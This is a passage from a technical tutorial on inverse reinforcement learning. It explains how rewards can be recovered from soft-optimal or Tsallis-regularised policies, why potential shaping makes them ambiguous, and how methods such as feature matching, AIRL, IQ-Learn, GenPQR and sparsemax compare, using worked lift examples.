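The quantity Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of action a, and the first equation in this section shows that it equals λ log π(a|s). The observer therefore knows the advantage of every action. It is always negative here, because V(s) includes the entropy bonus for the current choice and Q(s,a) doesn't. Subtracting the advantages of two actions removes V(s) and leaves the difference between their Q-values, which in the lift is 1.386 for every choice of v. Each such difference combines two things, namely how much more the agent enjoys the action itself and how much more it values what follows. In symbols,

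λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b]).

If both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the last term is zero and the observer learns the difference in immediate reward exactly. Suppose the lift had two buttons for floor B, one of them sticky. If the agent pressed the clean button three times as often as the sticky one, the reward for pressing the clean button would be higher by log 3 = 1.10. The observer could not compare pressing the sticky button with going to A in this way because the two lead to different floors. Even if the agent is short-sighted, with γ = 0, the formula becomes r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), so the observer can compare rewards only between actions in the same state.

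The policy also determines how much better one plan is than another in the same environment, since shaping preserves such differences. Starting from A, an agent that always heads for B collects 13.86 under the original reward, while one that always stays in A collects 0. Under the reward with v = 0, the first plan collects −2.23 and the second −16.09, so the difference is still 13.86. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity does no harm if the behavioural model is correct and the observer uses the reward in the same, unchanged environment, because every reward in the class then ranks all policies in the same order.

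The size of the difference, unlike its sign, depends on knowing λ, because only the ratio of reward to λ affects the policy.

### Comparison with an ordinary optimal agent

An agent without an entropy bonus leaves much more open. Suppose it always heads for B. Let c(s,a) be the amount by which action a falls short of the best action in state s, measured in Q-values. The rewards that explain its behaviour all have the form

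r(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s')] − c(s,a),

where c(s,a) is zero for the action that the agent takes and any nonnegative number for the other. The values v(A) and v(B) are free as before, but now the two shortfalls are free as well. They could be 0.01 and 500. For the soft-optimal agent, the gap between the Q-values has to be 1.386 in both states.

With 10 states and 5 actions, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy form a 10-dimensional affine subspace of the 50-dimensional reward space, while those that fit an ordinary deterministic optimal policy fill a 50-dimensional region. Shaping accounts for 10 of the region's dimensions. The other 40 come from the shortfalls in value of the unchosen actions, four in each state, relative to the chosen one. The observer knows only that these shortfalls aren't negative.

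This matters when we evaluate policies other than the optimal one. Suppose one proposed reward has a shortfall of 1 for staying in A and 5 for leaving B. Starting from A, an agent that never leaves A loses 1 at every step relative to the optimal policy, or 10 in total. An agent that switches floors at every step loses 5 each time it leaves B, or 23.7 in total. If we exchange the two shortfalls, the agent that never leaves A loses 50 and the one that keeps switching loses only 4.7. Both rewards explain the observed behaviour equally well, but they rank the two bad policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate prove that such differences in ranking are possible in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, even if the observer knows all the optimal actions.

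A soft-optimal agent's occasional trips to A settle both shortfalls, but only if λ log π really does measure what a choice costs.

### Choosing one reward from the class

Software has to return a single reward. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives λ log π(a|s). Belomestny and colleagues instead choose v to minimize the reward's mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the agent visits it in the long run. The bound above implies that this choice is unique.

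In the lift, the agent spends 80% of its time in B, and the method gives v(A) = 4.45 and v(B) = 5.14. The resulting reward is −1.16 for staying in A, −0.40 for leaving A, 0.29 for staying in B and −0.47 for leaving B. An agent with this reward cares partly about which floor it is on and partly about which action it takes, whereas the agent that generated the policy cared only about the floor. Belomestny and colleagues describe their reward as a representative of the class and don't claim that it removes the ambiguity without a further criterion.

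Such a convention is useful for comparing estimates, because two data sets from the same agent should then lead to nearly the same answer, but it is not evidence about what the agent wants. An observer with real evidence, such as knowing that the reward depends only on the state or having seen the agent act in a second environment, can narrow the class of consistent rewards.

### Fixed horizons

When the problem ends after T steps, the policy, the reward and the value function can all change over time. The inversion becomes

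r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s')],

with v_T equal to whatever the agent receives at the end. Cao and colleagues derive this version by rearranging the soft Bellman equations, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it for problems with no terminal reward. The proof needs no inequality. At the last step the next value is known, so the formula gives the correct value function there, and the same check then works for the step before it and so on back to the start.

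The number of free values is now T|S|, one for each state and time step. The known terminal reward fixes only the values after the last action. Estimating π_t for each t also requires many separate episodes, whereas a single long run is enough to estimate a policy that doesn't change over time.

For a given policy, the equation is linear in the rewards and values together, so all the solutions can be described by a system of linear equations. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra in this way to characterise several notions of identifiability, and tests the results in a grid world. The method also lets the observer add prior knowledge as reward features.

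### Continuous states and actions

Counting states and actions no longer works when there are infinitely many actions, such as the angles to which a driver can turn a steering wheel. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, for problems with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and bounded rewards. It replaces the action probabilities with a probability density p_t(a|s), which for the soft-optimal agent is again exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/λ).

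Suppose someone adds a function h_t(s,a) to the reward, and let ψ_t(s) be the resulting change in the value function. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, the logarithm of its density does too, and so

0 = h_t(s,a) + E[ψ_{t+1}(s')] − ψ_t(s).

This makes h potential shaping, by the same algebra as before. But observed behaviour guarantees the equation only at states and actions the agent reaches, apart from exceptions with total probability zero. By the theorem, two rewards therefore lead to the same distribution over paths exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a function that is zero, with probability one, along the agent's paths.

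Some of these extra changes are harmless. For example, a special reward for turning the wheel by exactly 10 degrees has no effect because any single angle has probability zero. Others matter because the observer learns nothing about states that the agent can't reach from its starting position. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the excluded set is the same for every reward, because all soft-optimal policies spread their density over all the actions. The environment, rather than the agent's reward, therefore determines which states the agent never visits.

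Belomestny and colleagues study the infinite-horizon discounted problem with continuous states and finitely many actions, and derive the same formula as Cao and colleagues. In both results for continuous spaces, v is a function of the state rather than a finite list of numbers, so the class of rewards is infinite-dimensional unless the observer restricts it.

Cao and colleagues study the restriction to quadratic rewards for an agent that controls a single number. The value function is then also quadratic, v(s) = β₂s² + β₁s + β₀, which leaves three free coefficients. Suppose a room is s degrees above the ideal temperature and a person changes it by a degrees, so that the next state is s + a. The change a follows a normal distribution with mean −s/2 and variance 1/2. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Up to an additive constant, log π(a|s) is −(a + s/2)².

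With v = 0, this is also the reward, and it describes a person who likes to halve the error at each step and doesn't care about the temperature. With v(s) = −0.556s², the cross term between a and s cancels, and the reward becomes about −0.31s² − 0.5a², which describes someone who dislikes being too hot or too cold and dislikes making large adjustments. Most people would find the second explanation more natural, but both people adjust the temperature in exactly the same way.

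## How is a reward estimated from demonstrations?

An observer usually doesn't know the agent's policy exactly and has to work from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The observer can search for a reward whose soft-optimal policy reproduces the demonstrations, or estimate the policy first and calculate a reward from it with the formula r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]. In both cases, more than one reward is consistent with the demonstrations, so the method needs some other basis for choosing one.

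### Matching feature counts

The classical algorithm searches directly for the weights θ of a reward θ·φ(s,a). It assumes that the observer knows the features φ, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. The feature counts of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent following it can expect to collect. The demonstrator's counts come from averaging these totals over the demonstrations. The algorithm then adjusts the weights θ until the model's counts agree with them:

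1. Start with any weights, such as zero.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the reward θ·φ(s,a), which gives the soft-optimal policy.
3. Calculate how often this policy visits each state, and use the visits to find its feature counts.
4. Add to θ a small multiple of the demonstrator's counts minus the model's counts.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the counts agree.

We return to the lift with the better view, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the observer knows that the agent earns nothing on floor A and an unknown amount θ per step on floor B, whichever button it presses. The only feature is whether the agent is in B. The demonstrator starts in A and heads for B with probability 0.8 at every step, so its count is 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7.2. With a step size of 0.3, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

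| Step | θ | Model's probability of heading for B | Model's count | Demonstrator's count minus model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 6.07 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.74 | 6.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.77 | 6.89 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.80 | 7.19 | 0.01 |

The weight approaches the true value of 1.54. The algorithm finds the true reward here because the observer correctly assumed that A earns nothing and that the buttons don't matter. If the observer also gives A a weight, raising both weights by the same amount doesn't change the policy. With both weights starting at zero, the algorithm then ends with −0.77 for A and 0.77 for B. The demonstrations determine only the gap of 1.54 between the weights, so their even split around zero comes from the starting point.

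### Why the difference in counts is a gradient

Step 4 looks like a rule of thumb, but it is gradient ascent on the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's choices. Each choice has log probability (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ, and Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. If we weight the log probability of the choice at time t by γ^t and add up along the demonstrator's path, each later V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In expectation these terms cancel, leaving

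λ × expected log-likelihood = θ·(demonstrator's counts) − V(s₀).

The derivative of the first term with respect to θ is the demonstrator's counts. V(s₀) is the most that any policy can earn, including its entropy bonus. A small increase in one weight changes the reward that the current policy collects, in proportion to its count for that feature. It also shifts the optimal policy slightly, but the current policy is already at a maximum, so this shift has no first-order effect on the value. The derivative of V(s₀) is therefore the model's counts, and

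gradient of the log-likelihood = (demonstrator's counts − model's counts)/λ.

In the lift, V(A) is 10 log 2 = 6.93 when θ = 0, so the log-likelihood starts at −6.93. At the true weight, the log-likelihood is 1.54 × 7.2 − 16.09 = −5.00. No weight can give a higher value, because 5.00 is the discounted entropy of the demonstrator's choices.

Every local maximum of this expected log-likelihood is global, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a worse one. For any fixed policy, the return is an affine function of θ. V(s₀) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex. The log-likelihood is an affine function minus V(s₀), so it is concave.

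The main drawback is the amount of computation, because step 2 solves a complete forward problem for every small change in the weights. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-loop scheme that needs less computation because it updates the policy only once between reward steps. An ordinary gradient step can still overshoot and reduce the likelihood. The paper's own method restricts each reward update to a region where the likelihood must rise, although the guarantee assumes that the algorithm computes the policy exactly after each update.

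### The min-max form and maximum likelihood

Many papers write the same problem as a game:

minimise over r, maximise over π: (return of π under r + λ × entropy of π) − (demonstrator's return under r).

For a given reward, the maximising player finds the soft-optimal policy, so the first bracket becomes V(s₀). The minimising player then chooses a reward that minimises the demonstrator's shortfall from that optimum. With the demonstrator's exact feature counts, this shortfall equals −λ times the expected log-likelihood, so the game and maximum likelihood have the same solution.

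With a finite number of demonstrations, the two can differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in their 2026 paper that, for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, every recorded path satisfies

−λ × log-likelihood = min-max loss + Σ (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]),

where each expectation is over the possible next states, and the sum also includes the random choice of the starting state. The sum measures luck, meaning how much better the states that occurred were than those the agent could expect. Luck averages out over infinitely many demonstrations but not over a finite sample. If the environment is deterministic, there is no luck and the methods agree on any sample.

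Suppose a child on the ground floor presses one of two lift buttons, green or red, once. Green takes the lift up half the time, and red never does anything. The child receives a reward of θ for ending up on the upper floor, and λ = 1. In 100 trials, the child presses green 60 times, and the lift goes up on 36 of these instead of the expected 30. The lift would go up at least 36 times in 60 green presses about 8% of the time.

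Maximum likelihood uses only the child's choices. The odds of 60 to 40 must equal exp(θ/2), so θ = 0.81. The min-max method matches the number of arrivals upstairs. To arrive 36 times in 100 trials, a model child has to press green 72 times, which requires θ = 1.89. This estimate is higher because the lift happened to go upstairs more often than expected, which the method treats as evidence of the child's preference. If the true probability of pressing green is 60%, the min-max estimate of θ has a standard error of about 0.76 after 100 trials, compared with 0.41 for maximum likelihood.

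The same luck term can make maximum likelihood harder to compute. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with a single demonstration. In the starting state, action a always leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a earns θ_x in x and θ_y in y, and action b earns nothing. The demonstrator chooses b, arrives in y and chooses a. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 for the weights (2, 4) and 1.48 for (−4, 2), but 1.64 at the point halfway between them. So this loss is not convex, and a search that only moves downhill might not get past the ridge. The min-max loss is convex even when computed from samples, because it is a maximum of linear functions. It remains an open question whether any algorithm can be both as accurate as maximum likelihood and reliably computable in a random environment.

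In the same paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that if the observer considers every reward of the form λ log p(a|s), where p is any policy in some class, the min-max method gives exactly the policy that maximum likelihood would choose from that class. This holds even on a finite sample from a random environment, because every such reward has a value function of zero and the luck term vanishes. In this case, solving an MDP adds nothing to behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning predicts better only if a simple reward explains behaviour that is hard to describe directly. For example, describing a driver's route choices directly may take a separate probability at each junction of a large road network, while a reward that explains them may need only a few weights for time, distance and turns.

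### How many demonstrations are enough

For a linear reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the min-max estimate's excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's paths and the model's paths falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of independent demonstrations. Earlier bounds fell in proportion to 1/√n. Halving this divergence therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. The squared error in the reward's weights also falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error in the weights takes four times as many demonstrations.

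The guarantee holds for a fixed number of steps and bounded features, once n is large enough. The demonstrator doesn't have to visit every state, or even be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. If no weights fit exactly, the estimate approaches the best-fitting ones, and the excess divergence is measured relative to theirs. However, the loss must curve upwards in every direction of θ. This excludes any set of features that can express potential shaping, such as separate weights for floors A and B, because the loss is then flat along some direction. The guarantee of convergence to a single θ therefore depends on choosing features that remove this ambiguity.

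Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound. When some weights in the class are exactly right, every method's worst-case squared error is at least a constant times λd/n, if errors in each direction are weighted by the curvature of the loss. The min-max method achieves this rate in deterministic environments, up to logarithmic factors. In random environments its error can be larger because the randomness of the transitions adds to it. With the unreliable green button, its squared error is 3.5 times that of maximum likelihood. These results are theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave their effect in practical problems to later empirical work.

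### Adversarial methods and inverse soft Q-learning

In large environments, the observer can't solve the soft Bellman equations exactly or list useful features by hand. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the linear reward with a neural network called a discriminator. The discriminator tries to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner receives a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Training alternates between the discriminator and the learner's policy network.

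GAIL mainly returns a policy. If the learner copies the demonstrator perfectly, the best discriminator gives every state-action pair a probability of one half, so the reward derived from it is constant. An agent trained from scratch on that reward would learn nothing about the task.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the discriminator a special form so that some information survives. With λ = 1, the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the demonstrator is

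exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's policy. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, this probability is again one half, but now that means exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the log of the demonstrator's policy. AIRL also splits f into g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), in which g plays the part of the reward and h that of the value function. This is the inversion formula rearranged, so g can be a usable reward, but only under strong conditions, such as a reward that depends on the state alone and deterministic transitions.

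Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the separate reward network. It searches over Q-functions, since each one determines a softmax policy and also a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], with V(s') = log Σ exp(Q(s',b)), summed over actions b.

Chen and colleagues show that the core of its objective is the same expected log-likelihood as before, with this implicit reward in place of θ·φ. The likelihood can't separate Q-functions that differ only by a function of the state, so an added penalty on large rewards determines which one is learned. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) analyse a common version that applies the penalty equally to the demonstrator's and the learner's state-action pairs. They find that it amounts to fitting a reward of 1/c for the demonstrator's pairs and −1/c for the learner's, where c is the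 strength of the penalty. Doubling c therefore halves these target rewards even when the demonstrator's behaviour is unchanged.

For a given learner, the best reward under this penalty is the difference between the demonstrator's and the learner's visit frequencies, divided by c times their sum. It is zero wherever the learner visits as often as the demonstrator. IQ-Learn returns a reward, but it is primarily a method for finding a policy. Chen and colleagues add that a reward read from Q depends on the environment's transitions and may become inaccurate if those transitions change.

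### Estimating the policy first

The two-step method starts by predicting the action from the state, which is an ordinary classification problem. Any classifier that outputs probabilities works, including the policy from GAIL or AIRL. The observer then needs a normalisation, a condition that selects one function v and therefore one reward.

Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's model of engine replacement, for example, one option has a reward of zero by convention. Hotz and Miller's method of working from choice probabilities supplies the first step, and Magnac and Thesmar's identification result also takes the utility of one action as known. Call this action a₀ and its known reward g(s). The inversion formula for a₀ is

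g(s) = λ log π(a₀|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a₀],

and rearranging it gives an equation for v:

v(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[v(s')|s,a₀].

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes a₀ and receives g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) at each step. The term −λ log π(a₀|s) is what the demonstrator gains from being free to choose other actions. It is small if the demonstrator nearly always takes a₀ and large if it rarely does. The equation is linear in v, contains no unknown rewards, and has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Substituting this solution for v into the inversion formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

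In the lift, let a₀ be "stay". If the observer knows that staying earns 0 in A and 1.54 in B, the equations are v(A) = 1.61 + 0.9v(A) and v(B) = 1.54 + 0.22 + 0.9v(B). Their solutions, 16.09 and 17.63, are the agent's true values, and the inversion formula then gives the true reward. Suppose instead the observer assumes that staying earns 0 on both floors, because doing nothing seems neutral. Then v(B) becomes 2.23, and the formula gives a reward of 13.86 for going from A to B and −13.86 for going back. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, so the observer couldn't detect the mistake even with unlimited demonstrations.

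*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method to cases where a weighted average of the rewards in each state is known. For each state, the observer chooses weights μ(a|s) that sum to one and specifies the average g(s) = Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a). Putting all the weight on one action gives the earlier case, where that action's reward is known, and equal weights make g(s) the unweighted average. Averaging the inversion formula with the weights μ again gives a linear equation for v with one solution.

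The paper's algorithm, called GenPQR, solves the equation without knowing the transition probabilities. With λ = 1, it works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier to estimate π(a|s).
2. Start with an auxiliary function F(s,a) = 0.
3. For each recorded transition from s to s' under action a, calculate the target log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(b|s') F(s',b), summed over actions b.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the target from s and a, use it as the new F, and repeat from step 3.
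5. Return the reward F(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) F(s,b) + g(s).

The regression averages over the next states in the data, so it does the work of the expectation E[v(s')].

### Errors and experiments

An error in the estimated policy can cause a much larger error in the estimated reward. Suppose the observer sees 100 visits to each floor of the lift. The estimated probability of staying in A is then 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04, and its logarithm has a standard error of 0.2. The known-action equation multiplies this error by 1/(1 − γ) = 10, because v adds up the same error over all future steps. The estimated reward for going from A to B has a standard error of about 2.1.

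The bounds for GenPQR contain the same factor. If the classifier and the regression belong to suitable classes, the reward error falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observed transitions, multiplied by a term that grows as 1/(1 − γ). The error is also larger when some actions are very rare, because a small error in a small probability causes a large error in its logarithm. The theorem assumes that the agent takes every action with at least some minimum probability, that the data cover the states and actions used in the normalisation, and that the regression can approximate its targets well.

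The paper tests the algorithm in a simulated environment with five-dimensional states, deterministic transitions, five actions and γ = 0.9. One action always has a true reward of zero, and both GenPQR and DeepPQR, an earlier known-action method, receive this information. The table shows averages over 100 runs with 1,000 training sequences of ten steps each. Lower prediction loss means better predictions of held-out actions.

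| Method | Prediction loss | Mean squared reward error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, policy from behaviour cloning | 1.546 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, policy from AIRL | 1.608 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR, policy from AIRL | 1.608 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Neural maximum-entropy IRL | 1.624 | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| AIRL's own reward | 1.608 | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Logarithm of AIRL's policy | 1.608 | 3.40 | 0.37 |

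The four rows with a loss of 1.608 use the same policy, so they predict behaviour equally well, but their reward errors range from 0.63 to 3.40. An observer therefore couldn't choose between them from their predictions alone. The comparison favours the known-action methods because only they are given a true fact about the reward. AIRL is further disadvantaged because its reward network ignores the action, which matters in this environment. The experiment therefore shows how well GenPQR uses a correct normalisation, but does not test how often real observers have one. GenPQR's error also depends on the regression method, and rose to 1.07 when boosted decision trees replaced the neural network.

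GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is greatest when the known action is rare. DeepPQR estimates the value function only from transitions that follow that action, while GenPQR can learn from all transitions. With 200 training sequences and the known action taken 16% of the time, GenPQR's error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 sequences and the action taken 25% of the time, GenPQR's error was 0.60 and DeepPQR's was 0.70. In a separate test with 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

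A normalisation can also come from data. This requires two data sets from agents that follow the same policy, one with states and actions but no rewards, and the other with states and noisy rewards but no actions. The second data set gives the average reward in each state, which GenPQR can use as g(s) with μ = π. In a test with 20 actions, 100 sequences of reward data gave no clear improvement over knowing that one action earns zero. With 5,000 sequences, the error fell from 0.443 to 0.210. This g(s) is measured, so unlike an assumed zero, it is evidence about the reward the agent receives.

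### The least-squares reward

An observer with no such knowledge can use the least-squares reward of Belomestny and colleagues, for which v minimises the long-run average

E[(λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a])²].

At the minimum, the derivative of the mean square with respect to each v(s) is zero, so the average reward in a state equals γ times the average reward on the steps that led into it. In the lift, the average reward in A is −0.55, which is 0.9 times the average of −0.61 on the steps into A.

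The condition implies that, over all states, the average reward on the current step equals γ times the average reward on the previous step. In the long run these two averages are equal, and since γ is below 1, both must be zero. The least-squares criterion therefore gives every demonstrator a reward that averages exactly zero, however it behaves and however good or bad its situation is.

The least-squares method is attractive in practice because it is stable. Its reward is what remains of λ log π after subtracting the part that potential shaping can account for, and this subtraction never increases the mean-square error. If the observer knows the transition probabilities and the long-run visit frequencies, the method doesn't multiply errors in λ log π by 1/(1 − γ), as the known-action method does.

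Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood from one long recording of N steps. Successive steps are correlated, so the effective sample size is roughly N divided by the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the agent's state barely depends on where it started. If the policy class has a limited number of parameters and contains the true policy, and no penalty is used, the squared error in the reward falls in proportion to the mixing time divided by N, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the agent settles quickly into its long-run behaviour and that every policy in the class gives each action at least some minimum positive probability.

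Learning is slower with fewer assumptions about the policy. If the Q-values are known only to be smooth functions of a d-dimensional state, with smoothness β (roughly the number of derivatives), the squared error falls as N^(−2β/(2β+d)). For β = 2, ten times as much data reduces the squared error by a factor of 4.6 in two dimensions, but only 1.9 in ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, even when the observer knows the shaping part of the reward, so no choice of normalisation can improve this rate.

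When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm approximates v with a fixed set of basis functions and updates the estimate one transition at a time, using a second, independent recording. This adds terms to the error bound for the approximation and the updates. The approximation term shrinks only when the observer uses more basis functions, not more data. Another term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, so the bound is of little use for estimating how much data a real problem would need.

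The original feature-matching algorithm implicitly makes a similar choice. Suppose it has a separate weight for every state-action pair and starts with all weights at zero. Each step follows the difference between two sets of counts, which is always perpendicular to potential shaping, so no step moves the reward in a shaping direction. The algorithm therefore ends at the consistent reward with the smallest sum of squares, this time with every pair counted equally. Here are the rewards that the different choices give for the agent in the lift.

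| Choice | Stay in A | Go from A to B | Stay in B | Go from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 |
| Staying earns 0 in A and 1.54 in B | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Least squares, weighted by visits | −1.16 | −0.40 | 0.29 | −0.47 |
| Feature matching from zero | −0.73 | 0.04 | 0.73 | −0.04 |

All five rewards lead to the same behaviour in this lift, so no demonstration in it can favour one row over another. The third row is the true reward, but the observer can know this only with independent grounds to believe that staying earns 0 in A and 1.54 in B.

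## How does the agent's policy change under Tsallis entropy?

The softmax policy, and every reward calculated from it, depends on the agent's bonus being Shannon entropy. With some versions of Tsallis entropy, the agent never takes a sufficiently poor action, and with others it takes very poor actions far more often than a softmax agent would.

### A family of entropies

The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed this generalisation of entropy in 1988. For action probabilities p(a), it is

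S(p) = k(1 − Σ p(a)^q)/(q − 1), summed over actions a.

The index q is a positive number that determines how strongly the entropy responds to small probabilities, and k is a positive scale. The formula is 0/0 at q = 1, but it approaches k times the Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. This is because p^q = p × exp((q − 1) log p), which is close to p + (q − 1) p log p when q is close to 1. Since the probabilities sum to one, the numerator is close to −k(q − 1) Σ p log p, and dividing by q − 1 gives −k Σ p log p.

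Two other values of q lead to simple policies. With q = 2 and k = 1/2, the entropy is ½(1 − Σ p²). The sum Σ p² is the probability that two independent choices in the same state match, so the entropy is half the probability that they differ. With q = 1/2 and k = 1, the entropy is 2(Σ √p − 1). The square root magnifies small probabilities, so an action with probability 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the sum.

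The index q also determines how much the agent gains from having more options. With Shannon entropy, each step in a room with ten identical buttons is worth 2.3λ more than a step in a room with one. The difference is 4.3λ with q = 1/2 and 0.45λ with q = 2. For q = 2, it stays below 0.5λ however many buttons there are.

Papers differ in their choice of k and in their notation. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2017) uses the formula above with k = 1/2. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula but sets k = 1 in some of its plots. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), a paper on neural networks for language, has a formula that corresponds to k = 1/q. This agrees with k = 1/2 at q = 2, but at q = 1/2 it gives k = 2 instead of 1. That paper also uses α for the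 index, while Lee, Choi and Oh use α for the temperature.

Only the product λk affects behaviour, so doubling k has the same effect as doubling λ. Using λ from one paper in a formula from another can therefore make every Q-value difference wrong by a constant factor.

### Regularised MDPs

Shannon and Tsallis entropy both fit into a general framework from Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. The agent maximises

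E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) − Ω(π(·|s_t)) ) ], summed over time steps t,

where the regulariser Ω is a strictly convex function of the action probabilities. Strict convexity means that a mixture of two different distributions always has a lower Ω than the average of their two values, so the agent has a reason to mix its actions. Setting Ω to −λ times the Shannon entropy gives the soft-optimal agent.

In a state with known Q-values, the most that the agent can get is

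Ω*(Q) = max over p of ( Σ p(a) Q(s,a) − Ω(p) ).

This function is the convex conjugate of Ω. For Shannon entropy it is λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), and in general V(s) = Ω*(Q(s,·)). Strict convexity ensures that only one distribution reaches the maximum, and this distribution is the gradient of Ω*:

π(a|s) = ∂Ω*(Q)/∂Q(s,a).

If the Q-value of one action rises by a small amount ε, an agent that keeps its old policy gains π(a|s)ε. The best policy also shifts, but this has no first-order effect on the gain, as with the gradient of the likelihood. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the same property to study agents that observe only part of the state.

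Value iteration converges to a single value function by the same argument as with Shannon entropy, because raising Q-values never lowers Ω*, and adding a constant to all of them adds that constant to Ω*.

Geist and colleagues assume that Ω is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some positive number. This limits how quickly the policy can change with the Q-values. The negative Tsallis entropy is strongly convex for q up to 2. For larger q and three or more actions, its curvature can approach zero as probabilities approach zero, but it is still strictly convex, which is enough to make the optimal policy unique.

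### The first-order condition

For Tsallis entropy, the agent chooses p(a) in each state to maximise

Σ p(a) Q(s,a) + λk(1 − Σ p(a)^q)/(q − 1),

subject to the probabilities summing to one and none of them being negative. Let μ be the Lagrange multiplier for the sum. For every action that the agent uses, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s,a) − λkq p(a)^(q−1)/(q − 1) = μ.

Solving this for p(a) when q is above 1 gives

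π(a|s) = [ max( (q − 1)(Q(s,a) − μ)/(λkq), 0 ) ]^(1/(q−1)).

This is a special case of Jeon and colleagues' formula for a broader family of regularisers. When q is below 1, the factor q − 1 is negative, so μ must be greater than every Q-value and the cut-off at zero never applies.

Each state has its own μ. Raising μ lowers the probability of every action in use, so only one value makes the probabilities sum to one, and bisection can find it. Adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state raises μ by that amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Potential shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state equally, so it doesn't change this agent's behaviour, just as it doesn't change a softmax agent's.

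Lee and colleagues show for q = 2 that each state can be treated separately, even though changing the policy in one state also affects how often the agent visits others. When they differentiate the whole discounted objective, the derivative with respect to π(a|s) is the one-state derivative multiplied by the discounted number of visits to s. This number is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't affect which probabilities are best.

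### Sparsemax

With q = 2 and k = 1/2, the formula becomes

π(a|s) = max( (Q(s,a) − μ)/λ, 0 ).

This is sparsemax, which *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced for neural networks that assign labels or give some words more weight than others. The multiplier μ is now a threshold. An action with a Q-value at or below μ has probability zero, and above μ the probability rises linearly with the Q-value.

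If the agent uses its m best actions, their probabilities sum to one only if μ equals the sum of their Q-values minus λ, divided by m. Martins and Astudillo find m by sorting. Slightly rearranged, their procedure is:

1. Sort the actions from the highest Q-value to the lowest.
2. For each action, add up the amounts by which the better actions' Q-values exceed its own.
3. Keep the actions for which this total is less than λ.
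4. Calculate μ from the Q-values of the actions that remain, and apply the formula.

Suppose a state has three actions with Q-values of 1, 0.5 and −1, and λ = 1. The totals in step 2 are 0, 0.5 and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the agent uses only the first two actions. The threshold is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25, and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

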